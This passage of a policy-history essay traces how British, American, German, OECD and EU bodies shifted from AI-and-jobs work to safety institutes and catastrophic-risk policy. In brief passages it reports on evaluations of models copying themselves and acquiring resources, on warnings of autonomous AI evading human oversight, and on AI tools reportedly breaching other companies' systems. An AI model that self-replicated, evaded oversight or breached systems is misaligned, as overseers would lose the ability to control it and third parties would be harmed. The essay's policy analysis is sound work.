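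The researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, the AI safety nonprofits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. The taskforce also brought in organisations with relevant experience. ARC Evals had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on how AI might help hackers.

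The advisory board combined AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, with the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. It also had a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard, to speak about practical uses of AI. The taskforce listed no labour economist among its first members.

The older bodies lost out in the pivot. Hall told the Lords committee in October 2023 that the government had disbanded the AI Council in May or June and had "quietly let go" the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in August. She had heard that the Office for AI had grown a lot but was spending most of its time organising the summit. She no longer received official updates and wasn't sure whether she was still the government's AI skills champion. Jeremy Silver, who ran Digital Catapult, a publicly funded innovation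 centre, had also noticed that officials who had been working with his organisation on other subjects had moved over to the summit.

Hall thought Britain was now neglecting, among other subjects, how people whose jobs were under threat could retrain. She was speaking as someone who had lost an official role, and both she and Silver stressed that research funding and help for industry had continued. But a committee of peers took a similar view. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, it concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should give more weight to AI's opportunities and to nearer risks. The clearest case of displacement in the British record came in 2023, when work on catastrophic risk displaced other AI work, which is the opposite of what the delay argument says happened earlier.

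### What the taskforce inherited

The four inheritance tests (people, legal powers, money and written plans) give mixed results for Britain, and the help that came from older bodies had little to do with jobs.

The named staff came from elsewhere. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had worked in Downing Street, leading the prime minister's domestic private office. Before that he had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and worked on Brexit. According to the enabling argument, jobs offices supplied the skill of setting up a team quickly inside a government, but Ilott had learned it in other emergencies. Hogarth also thanked a team of "brilliant civil servants" without saying where they had worked before, so some may have come from the Office for AI. The Office does seem to have helped organise the summit, which was useful, but many people in Whitehall could have done that.

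The taskforce inherited no legal powers over AI developers. The Office for AI had no power to demand access to their models, so the taskforce relied on promises from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to give its researchers deep access. In 2021 the government had said it would use the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block company takeovers on security grounds, against a small number of worrying actors in AI. That act has nothing to do with employment, and it doesn't give officials a right to test models.

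Ministers announced the taskforce's £100 million when its main aim was still to help Britain compete economically. Within five months it had turned to safety, without waiting for the Treasury to approve a new organisation. The money did not come from the budget of the Office for AI or of a retraining scheme. This supports the enabling argument better than anything in the history of the Office for AI, but the motive was growth and the funding came after ChatGPT, so it can't show that work done before 2023 made a difference.

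The taskforce did several things that the 2021 strategy had suggested. It built up technical expertise, worked with the security services and leading researchers, and helped to establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for AI research in Bristol. But there is no sign that anyone used the strategy as a blueprint. Hogarth presented the work as a mission from the prime minister, and the taskforce's methods came from organisations such as ARC Evals. Hall, who had helped to develop the strategy, couldn't tell in October 2023 whether the government still had a functioning one. The strategy may have made it easier for officials to accept the subject as respectable.

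Overall, the employment frame contributed very little to British policy on catastrophic AI risk. The Commission for Employment and Skills, the one official body known to have studied automation in detail, closed years before there was a safety institute to inherit its work. The growth offices contributed a little more, providing a public commitment in 2021, some staff for the summit, and an economic reason for setting up the taskforce. Without them, Ilott and Hogarth would probably still have hired the same researchers, but they would have had fewer colleagues who knew the subject, and the first summit might have been harder to prepare in time.

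The record also gives the delay argument some support, but not for the whole decade. In 2016 the government was neglecting jobs as well as safety. The most plausible delay lasted about a year and a half, from September 2021, when the Office for AI took on the assessment of long-term risk, to the spring of 2023, when Donelan recruited one researcher and the prime minister began asking for more. It is unclear whether a government more worried about displaced workers would have lost more time or less.

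### The institute today

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its job is still to examine advanced AI for the government. In *AI Superintelligence*, a House of Lords exchange in February 2026, a minister said that the institute helps the government understand and assess serious AI risks, and that some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

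Loss of control is now an ordinary subject for parliamentary questions. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Peers asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. In 2016 the government would have answered a similar question with a list of learned societies, whereas ministers can now point to an institute with its own researchers.

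They have been slower to give it legal backing, though Britain built the expertise in a few months. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that in January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. A year later, with the law still not in place, a minister said in the House of Lords debate *Superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government was prepared to take further action but could not speculate about legislation.

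The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has meanwhile become the prime minister's AI adviser. She reports to the prime minister and the technology secretary, as Hogarth did. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, her job is to help the country benefit from AI and prepare for its impacts, and the role covers economic growth as well.

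## The United States: from the 2016 White House reports to the AI Safety Institute

In December 2016, the White House published a whole report on AI's effects on jobs, while general AI got only a few paragraphs in another report. Over the next six years, jobs were rarely the main reason for federal AI policy. Congress and the White House were more interested in competition with China, research funding and technical standards, and the work on standards led to the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The closest exception was an advisory committee that Congress created in 2020, whose remit came partly from an earlier bill about growth and work.

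### The two reports of 2016

In May 2016 the White House science office chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI to coordinate agencies and monitor the field. The office co-chaired it with the Commerce Department, and the National Science and Technology Council lists Michael Garris, a senior scientist at NIST, among the subcommittee's officers. The 20 participating departments and agencies included the Labor Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The motive at this stage was mostly research and coordination.

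The science office also ran five public workshops between May and July. The Pittsburgh workshop covered safety and control, the New York workshop covered social and economic impacts, and the other three covered law and governance, AI for social good, and emerging topics. Safety and jobs therefore started out with about the same standing. The October report had about three pages on safety and control and one on automation, because the White House had already decided to publish a longer report on jobs.

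The Council also noticed how little the Labor Department could do with AI. The department had $14 million for research and development, while the National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion. With so little research money, it could hardly have taken over federal AI policy in 2016, and it was a poor place for officials to learn how AI systems behave.

The follow-up, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out on 20 December, a month before Obama left office. It was plainly motivated by concern about jobs. The White House's economic, domestic policy, budget and science offices wrote the report, which gave estimates that between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. The higher figure matches Frey and Osborne's, and their institution, the Oxford Martin School (2016), announced that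 the White House had cited their research.

"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" compared these figures with ordinary turnover. Every three months, shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 per cent of American jobs, while other businesses added slightly more. The economy had repeatedly coped with this much change, but it might struggle if the losses came quickly or fell on occupations whose workers had few alternatives. The report predicted that low-paid and less educated workers would suffer most.

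"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy", a White House report from December 2016, proposed investing in AI, educating people for future jobs, and helping workers through the transition. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it called for six times as much money for job training. It also suggested wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by having to take a worse-paid job. If AI displaced a large share of the workforce, the report said, the government would need to consider stronger measures, including ways of creating jobs.

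The White House's December 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, noted that most of the measures it proposed would be worth taking even without AI. The National Science and Technology Council had made a similar argument about superintelligence in October. In both cases officials chose measures that didn't depend much on a forecast about AI, so they had less reason to keep checking the forecast.

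General AI got no comparable report. The closest equivalent was a passage in the research plan released with the October report that called for work on keeping self-improving systems faithful to their designers' goals. The Council also wanted its subcommittee to report regularly on milestones, but there is little public evidence that it did. The December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, singled out cyberdefence and fraud detection in describing the work that remained.

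The White House also handled uncertainty about automation differently from uncertainty about general AI. In a post announcing the December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, officials conceded that nobody could make specific predictions about automation and concluded that policymakers should prepare for a range of outcomes, including a large shock. The Council had seen little reason to change current policy in response to general AI, which the earliest expert estimate put at 2030. The difference is defensible because job loss was a familiar problem with familiar remedies, but an official who applied the December standard to general AI would have made some preparations for 2030.

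This is some of the best American evidence for the delay argument. The science office had only months left, some of its staff worked on the jobs report, and nobody wrote an equivalent report on general AI. But expert opinion had already given officials a reason not to write one, which complicates the argument.

### China, growth and a bill about work

The next administration quickly lost interest in the December report's subject. In March 2017 the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told Axios that AI taking over American jobs was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar. Officials had dismissed general AI in much the same way the year before.

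His attitude allows a rough test of whether worry about jobs had crowded out worry about catastrophe. If it had, the White House should have given catastrophe more attention once it stopped worrying about jobs, and there is little sign that it did. The test is rough because the election that ended the jobs agenda also removed the officials who had organised the safety workshop.

Members of Congress still cared about AI's effect on jobs. Gin (2018), on the blog Patent Docs, counted three bills in two months that would have set up an AI advisory committee or had the government report on AI's effects. The most important for later policy was the FUTURE of AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and Senate on 12 December 2017.

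In *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017), Senator Maria Cantwell's office complained that no part of the federal government "has ownership of the advancement of this technology". The sponsors wanted a named department to take responsibility for AI, mainly to help the technology develop. They listed growth, the workforce, privacy and bias as concerns, but did not mention losing control of AI.

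A 2017 U.S. House bill, the *Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have required the Commerce secretary to appoint a committee with 19 voting members, two of them from labour organisations. The committee would have studied whether AI would displace or create jobs, and how to use AI to retrain workers quickly.

The same bill called for the committee to advise on general AI. It defined the term almost word for word as the October 2016 report had, beginning with a "notional future" system. A definition used by White House science officials thus reached Congress in a bill largely about growth and work, which is a small example of what we would expect if the enabling argument were right. The bill listed ten subjects for advice, including rural communities and the open sharing of data, but safety and control were not among them.

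The bill did not pass in that Congress, and rivalry with China became a stronger motive. In August 2018 legislators used the annual defence bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its final report, in March 2021, was largely about staying ahead of China. The commissioners also wrote at length about skills, but they were worried about a shortage of technical people in government, and among other remedies they proposed an academy to train them.

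President Trump's February 2019 executive order on "maintaining American leadership" in AI covered worker training and directed NIST to plan how the government should take part in setting technical standards for AI. NIST's later role in safety came more from this instruction than from anything in the December 2016 report.

Rivalry with China is more likely than concern about jobs to have delayed American policy on catastrophic risk in these years, if any preoccupation did. Officials who fear falling behind have a reason to oppose limits on American developers, while those who fear mass unemployment don't and might even welcome a slower pace.

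### Where the advisory committee came from

In March 2020 the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee and its senior Republican introduced a research bill, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). They found that the federal government lacked a clear understanding of what AI could do, and that adequate standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI systems before and after deployment did not exist. Whittlestone and Clark made much the same complaint 17 months later.

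Cantwell and her colleagues tried again that summer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee* quotes Senator Edward Markey, a sponsor, on the need to understand how AI would affect "our workforce, our privacy, and our lives". LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* summarises a House version, under which the National Science Foundation rather than the Commerce Department would have set up the advisory committee.

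Congress passed neither bill on its own. It put a National AI Initiative Act into the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 after Congress overrode Trump's veto, which was unrelated to AI. *U.S. Advances AI Innovation with NAIIA* (Capezza, Patel and Shah, 2021) called the act the most significant American AI legislation up to then.

The United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists continued American leadership in AI research as the Initiative's first purpose and preparing the workforce as its third. The Act created a coordinating office under the White House science office and an interagency committee that had two years to write a strategic plan. It also required the Commerce secretary to set up a National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president on 13 subjects.

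The March 2020 research bill listed only nine. The Act includes all nine and adds four, which have close counterparts in the 2017 FUTURE of AI Act.

| Feature of the committee | FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 | Research bill, March 2020 | Act as passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets it up | Commerce | Energy | Commerce |
| Advice on workers displaced by technology | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advice on streamlining government operations | Yes | No | Yes |
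| Advice on responsibility when AI breaks the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advice on opportunities in rural areas | Yes | No | Yes, and in urban and tribal ones |
| Advice on general AI | Yes, on its development | Yes, on progress towards it | Yes, on progress towards it |
| Advice on whether safety is getting enough attention | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seats reserved for labour groups | 2 of 19 | None | None |

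It is unclear who combined the bills, but the Act almost certainly borrowed from the 2017 bill. Their passages on government operations, for example, both list "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery", in that order. The advisory committee therefore comes partly from a bill about work, which is the best American evidence that treating AI as a jobs issue enabled any later policy.

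The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the research bill already included the two duties closest to catastrophic risk, which were to advise on progress towards general AI and on safety. Its sponsors gave the committee no duty on jobs and instead asked the National Academies to study AI and the workforce. Without Cantwell's older bill, the committee would probably still have had to advise on general AI. The lasting contributions of her bill were the duty on displaced workers, three other duties unrelated to catastrophe, and perhaps the choice of Commerce, the department that later housed the safety institute.

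Commerce's responsibility for AI advice made it a natural place for a safety institute, but the institute would probably have gone there without it. Commerce was NIST's parent department, and NIST had been working on AI standards since before the Act.

For over a year after the law passed, the committee it required to track progress towards general AI had no members. Commerce formally set up the committee later in 2021, as ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee* reported, but didn't announce the members until April 2022. They included Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-authored the 2021 proposal on monitoring AI, and an official from the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The law required a first report by January 2022, but the committee didn't publish one until May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release.

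Britain's Office for AI had a similar problem with its September 2021 promise to assess long-term risk. General AI appeared in both countries' official documents before ChatGPT, but officials spent little time on it. The jobs study was also slow. The National Academies published it in November 2024, a year after the US government announced the safety institute.

### NIST's framework and a law on catastrophes

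Another part of the Act, which mattered more for catastrophic risk, gave NIST two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. A legal analysis on LexBlog traces NIST's duties under the Act to the March 2020 research bill, an earlier Senate bill with a similar purpose, and a third bill on AI research, which would have had NIST advance technical standards for AI. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the third bill on 22 July 2020, the same day it approved Cantwell's bill on AI's effects on society and work. NIST's new duties came from the standards bill rather than Cantwell's.

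NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. It has four parts, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it decides who is responsible for AI risk, works out what could go wrong with a particular system and for whom, tests for those problems, and acts on the results. The framework is voluntary, and most of it concerns ordinary failures such as bias, poor security and unreliability.

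The framework also advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. NIST staff had been drafting the framework since 2021, so this advice does not look like a reaction to ChatGPT. The advice is a single sentence with no test for when a risk is catastrophic, but American officials had never said so plainly in general guidance on AI when to stop.

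Congress had also just passed a law on catastrophic risk. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and it became law that December as part of another defence bill. It required the Homeland Security secretary and the head of the federal disaster agency to assess risks that could kill a large part of humanity, including threats from emerging technologies. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. It covered six risks, including AI.

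The bill's sponsors proposed it for disaster preparedness, before ChatGPT existed. It shows that legislators could take up human extinction without a shock from the AI industry or the involvement of an office that worked on jobs. It also shows the limits of what they would do without such a shock, since it required officials to assess the danger and plan for it but gave them no power over AI developers.

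### The 2023 order and the institute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both workers and catastrophic risk, but with very different tools. For workers, it mostly asked officials for reports and guidance, and it placed no new requirements on employers. The Council of Economic Advisers had 180 days to report on AI's effects on the labour market, which it had already covered in December 2016. The Labor Department had to assess how well agencies could support displaced workers and publish good practice for employers.

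The safety part required any developer training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. It also required officials to write guidelines for testing dangerous models and NIST to extend its risk framework to generative AI.

If the employment frame had still dominated in 2023, the stronger measures would probably have been in the part on workers. Biden could have required large employers to disclose the jobs they were replacing with AI, for example, but he didn't.

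Days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The institute passes the first inheritance test, on people, though jobs offices deserve hardly any of the credit. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the risk framework, became its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team and founded the organisation that started ARC Evals, which helped Britain's taskforce.

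The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the National Economic Council, one of the offices behind the December 2016 report. This is the closest personal link between the institute and an economic office. But Kelly, a lawyer and economic policy adviser, had also helped write the 2023 order. Her recruitment, like Ilott's in Britain, is evidence that people who know how government works are useful when it wants something done quickly.

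The legal powers came from elsewhere too. To make companies report on their models, Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows that the editors of the U.S. Code filed a note on the order under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, but this editorial choice doesn't mean that the Act supplied the power. The institute could not compel anyone to hand over a model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give it access to major models before and after release.

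The institute had little money, and none of it came from a jobs programme. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute for fiscal 2026.

The institute inherited substantial help from earlier policy only in the form of written plans. Its staff could start from a published framework and from NIST's long practice of writing tests with industry. Britain had nothing quite like this in June 2023, although it built a testing team faster. The American head start came from research and standards bills, and from Trump's 2019 order. The research bill of March 2020 had a title on NIST's AI work, so Congress would probably have passed something similar even if nobody in Washington had worried about automation.

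### What survived 2025 and 2026

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, but the institute continued under other names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Some of its work with companies continued. In February 2025 the institute signed a joint research agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers might help with either useful or harmful work. Scale tried it on about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. The government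 chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, so the motive by then was security.

The centre is struggling. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of NIST would fill in.

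The White House has meanwhile become more directly involved in the centre's work. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House to work under the science adviser and the national cyber director. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money. Either way, independence was one of the main things the institute inherited from NIST, and the centre is now losing some of it.

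The government's pre-release access to models has survived and in some ways become more important. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, Trump ordered a voluntary framework in June 2026 under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Like the Defense Production Act, export controls are a national security power that did not come from labour policy.

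Officials finished the details of the voluntary tests in August. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) describes them as tests of how well the most advanced models can hack. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework. So outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is testing for loss of control as well as hacking.

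In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, rename it again, and authorise $20 million a year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. According to the committee's summary, members also agreed to have the centre track autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such tracking would be closer to the monitoring of AI milestones that the White House wanted from a subcommittee in 2016 than anything the law now requires.

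Legislators have repeatedly proposed putting such a centre in the 2020 Act. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* describes a 2024 bill that would have amended the Act to create one, and a bill in the current Congress builds on the Act's definitions. These bills fit the enabling argument that an old AI law makes a new one easier to write, but the 2020 Act was mainly about research.

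Jobs policy has remained separate from safety policy. Obernolte is also working on a draft that would combine frontier safety with monitoring of AI's effects on workers, but Congress has so far asked for much less. According to Akin Gump's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package*, legislators encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effects on the economy, including how many jobs it destroys and creates.

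## Germany, the OECD and the EU: offices built for work and offices built for other ends

Britain and the United States are a weak test of the enabling argument, because hardly any of their AI bodies had jobs as a main subject. Germany's labour ministry and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that compares and coordinates economic policy, each set up a body to study AI and work. If worry about jobs gave governments capacity that they could later use on catastrophic risk, these bodies should have had some of that capacity. The evidence from the European Union is different, because its 2018 AI strategy kept jobs separate from ethics and law.

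### Germany's observatory and its safety institute

Germany's labour ministry launched its AI Observatory in Berlin on 3 March 2020, as part of its in-house think tank, the Policy Lab Digital, Work and Society. According to the OECD's *Observatory for AI in Work and Society* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, the observatory studies AI's impact on work and develops guidelines and policy recommendations with companies, unions and academics. Its output is not binding. The database still listed it as active in July 2025.

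Two publications from 2022 illustrate the work. Maham and Semenova (2022), in *KI-Indikatoren für das KI-Observatorium des BMAS*, used Twitter data to identify the main participants and current trends in the German-language debate about AI. *Arbeiten mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022), from the labour ministry (BMAS), collects the results of an expert dialogue on how people work with AI and favours designing systems around people rather than the technology. The Twitter project needed data scientists, but neither project required finding out what an AI model could do.

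One of the think tank's functions could have helped with catastrophic risk. Germany's federal government told parliament that the think tank's staff also carry out "strategic foresight", which means spotting political, social and technological developments early and analysing them continuously. A ministry with such a team was much better placed to follow up a warning about loss of control than the economy department in the 2018 example. If the team had sent the chancellery a paper on loss of control in 2021, that would be strong evidence for the enabling argument, but no such paper appears to be public.

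Other parts of the German state dealt with frontier AI after 2023. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity agency, led the government's work on AI security until 2026, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. The government appointed Antonio Krüger, head of the national AI research centre, for the international scientific report on AI safety that followed the Bletchley summit, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

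On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to found an AI Safety and Security Institute. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute would pool the government's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks. The digital and interior ministries set it up together, according to Invest in Berlin. It began as a "virtual" institution built on two existing agencies. The BSI covered security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy and telecoms networks, covered safety.

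*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, a detailed history of the institute by Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), does not mention the labour ministry. Industry also did not want the institute to handle labour questions. Pralle and colleagues note that industry associations argued that other bodies already dealt competently with labour law. Bitkom, the main digital trade association, proposed in its position paper *AI Security Institute* (2026) that the digital ministry take the lead and involve the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries.

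Germany's institute inherited much from older offices by the four inheritance tests, but not from the observatory. It draws on the existing capacities of the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, and is modelled mainly on the British institute. It has no regulatory powers. Proposals for its annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, and most are based on what Britain spends. The enabling argument's central mechanism, in which an existing office takes on a new duty, therefore did operate in Germany, but through offices that governments had built to protect computers and regulate networks.

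Building on older offices also has a drawback that is often missing from the enabling argument. The Bundesnetzagentur enforces the EU's AI Act in Germany. Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate to show the institute an unreleased model if the agency could use what it learns to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to act against them. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing confidential about particular developers.

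A defender of the delay argument could point out that Germany, which had an observatory for AI and work, decided to found a safety institute 31 months after Britain opened one, and more than two years after promising at a summit in Seoul to support such institutes. Ministers had heard about the risks of AI systems behaving autonomously before that decision, since the Bundesregierung (2025) answered a parliamentary question about them in July 2025.

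But there are other explanations for the wait. The BSI was already doing some of the work, and the EU had its own AI Office to supervise general-purpose models. The German government had also argued in late 2023 that developers of such models should regulate themselves, so that European companies could compete.

Anthropic's Mythos model probably prompted ministers to act. Earlier in 2026 the company had warned that the model could find vulnerabilities in operating systems, and had delayed its release. Newswav reported that the German government did not get access at first. Pralle and colleagues read the Security Council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity. Current proposals would have the institute study loss of control as well, but ministers have not settled its scope. As in 2023, a company's new model seems to have affected the timing more than anything a ministry had done beforehand.

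### The OECD's work on jobs and its work on AI policy

The German labour ministry also helped pay for the OECD's main research on AI and jobs. The OECD's *AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills* describes a programme that studies how AI affects labour markets and societies and identifies reforms governments need to make in employment, skills and social policy. One result was *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* (2023), a set of case studies of companies that had adopted AI. The programme's findings also went into the OECD's general review of German AI policy, according to Kooperation international's *OECD Artificial Intelligence Review zu Deutschland* (2024).

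Most of this programme is conventional labour economics, but as part of it the OECD also began developing "AI capability indicators", which describe what AI can and can't do in different areas of human performance. One of the scales covers social interaction, which helps labour economists judge whether AI could do the work of a receptionist or a carer. People worried about loss of control could use it too, since a system that understands what people believe and expect has one of the abilities it would need to deceive them.

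The indicators are the best evidence in any of these cases that a body created to study work produced something relevant to catastrophic risk. They are roughly the kind of measurement Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, but they would be only a start for a safety institute, because they don't show whether a system tends to undermine human control or what access it has. It is also unclear whether any safety institute has used them.

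The OECD's better-known AI work came from a different part of the organisation. Its digital-policy staff, together with government delegates and outside experts, produced the AI principles that member countries adopted in 2019. The same part of the organisation later handled work on AI incidents and on AI futures, which covers possible long-term risks. It also handled the framework companies use to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. This suggests that the OECD's interest in severe risk did not come from its programme on work.

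The two sides overlapped in part. OECD.AI, the online observatory that helps governments apply the 2019 principles, also houses the programme on work, and the OECD says the programme benefits from "synergies" with the rest of the observatory. German funding for jobs research may therefore have helped maintain a website, a network of officials and data that the people working on incidents also used. Any such contribution was probably small, and only the OECD's internal budgets could show its size. Officials may also have moved between the two kinds of work, and in a field this small, one or two such people could matter a good deal.

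The Global Partnership on AI, a separate group of governments, had a similar division of labour. The G7 group of large industrial democracies established it with other countries in 2020. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the partnership's 15 founding members pledged to support responsible, "human-centric" AI in line with the OECD principles. One of its original working groups studied the future of work, while others covered responsible AI, data governance, and innovation.

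G7 leaders endorsed the partnership at their summits in 2021 and 2022, but in 2023 they created a new initiative, the Hiroshima AI Process, to respond to generative AI. It produced a set of principles and a detailed, voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code recommends testing for biological threats, investing in cybersecurity, and evaluating whether models could replicate themselves, which is a loss-of-control risk.

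The code's written plans drew on voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had recently made to the Biden administration. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" those commitments. The future-of-work group had no evident part in it. In 2024, G7 ministers published a separate action plan on AI in the workforce, so the G7 continued to address jobs after its leaders had taken up safety.

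### The expert group's long-term concerns

The European Commission's AI strategy, published in April 2018, aimed to increase investment in AI, prepare for "socio-economic changes", and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. Jobs came under the second aim. For ethics, the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group with 52 members and asked it for ethics guidelines and separate recommendations on policy and investment.

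The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) included a section on "potential longer-term concerns". The group conceded that these concerns were speculative and might seem very unlikely, but said the harm could be very great. Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that make their own moral judgements and act on them), and general AI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that self-improving AI might "lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". It recommended keeping these possibilities in mind and spending money to reduce the uncertainty about them.

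An official EU body published this warning about loss of control four years before ChatGPT. But the section opens with a note that it had been "highly controversial" among the members, who had not agreed on how concerned to be and asked the public for advice. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

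The final guidelines, published in April, kept little of the section. Klöver and Fanta wrote in *No red lines* that it had "disappeared completely", a slight exaggeration, since a shortened passage on long-term concerns remained. The examples were moved to a footnote and attributed to some members, with a note that many others thought them unrealistic.

Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group and reported that Virginia Dignum, who works on the ethics of AI, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in. Thomas Metzinger, who later complained that AI policy ignored general AI, was one of the members who had wanted to include them. He agreed that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought the group should not ignore them.

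Industry had more to do with another deletion. Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had drawn up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as scoring citizens. Company representatives successfully pressed to remove the term. Twenty-three of the 52 members worked for companies, and industry had half the seats when lobbying associations were counted. Only four members were experts in ethics.

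Metzinger called the whole exercise "ethics washing", meaning that companies discuss ethics to put off regulation. In a newspaper article he wrote that the guidelines' substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed", though he still considered them the best in the world. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on text for the guidelines, was also disappointed. Both had lost an argument about the text, so their account of why they lost is not neutral. Still, the published draft confirms that the members disagreed, and comparing it with the final version confirms that the two men's side lost.

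The section is a clearer case of an early warning being set aside than the commission that British MPs recommended in 2016, because people involved objected specifically to the section's subject. They said the risk was unrealistic. Nobody seems to have argued that the group should discuss unemployment instead, and preparing for changes in work was a separate part of the European Commission's strategy. The section was cut because ethicists didn't believe in the risk, and perhaps partly because companies wanted AI to sound safe.

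The cut probably caused little delay. The guidelines were voluntary, and their main practical result was a 2020 checklist for developers. Even the parts that survived had limited influence on the Commission. When the Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained that it had not listened to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. If the longer section had survived, the Commission might have funded some research on general AI or reviewed the subject regularly. A regular review would have been useful in 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

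### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

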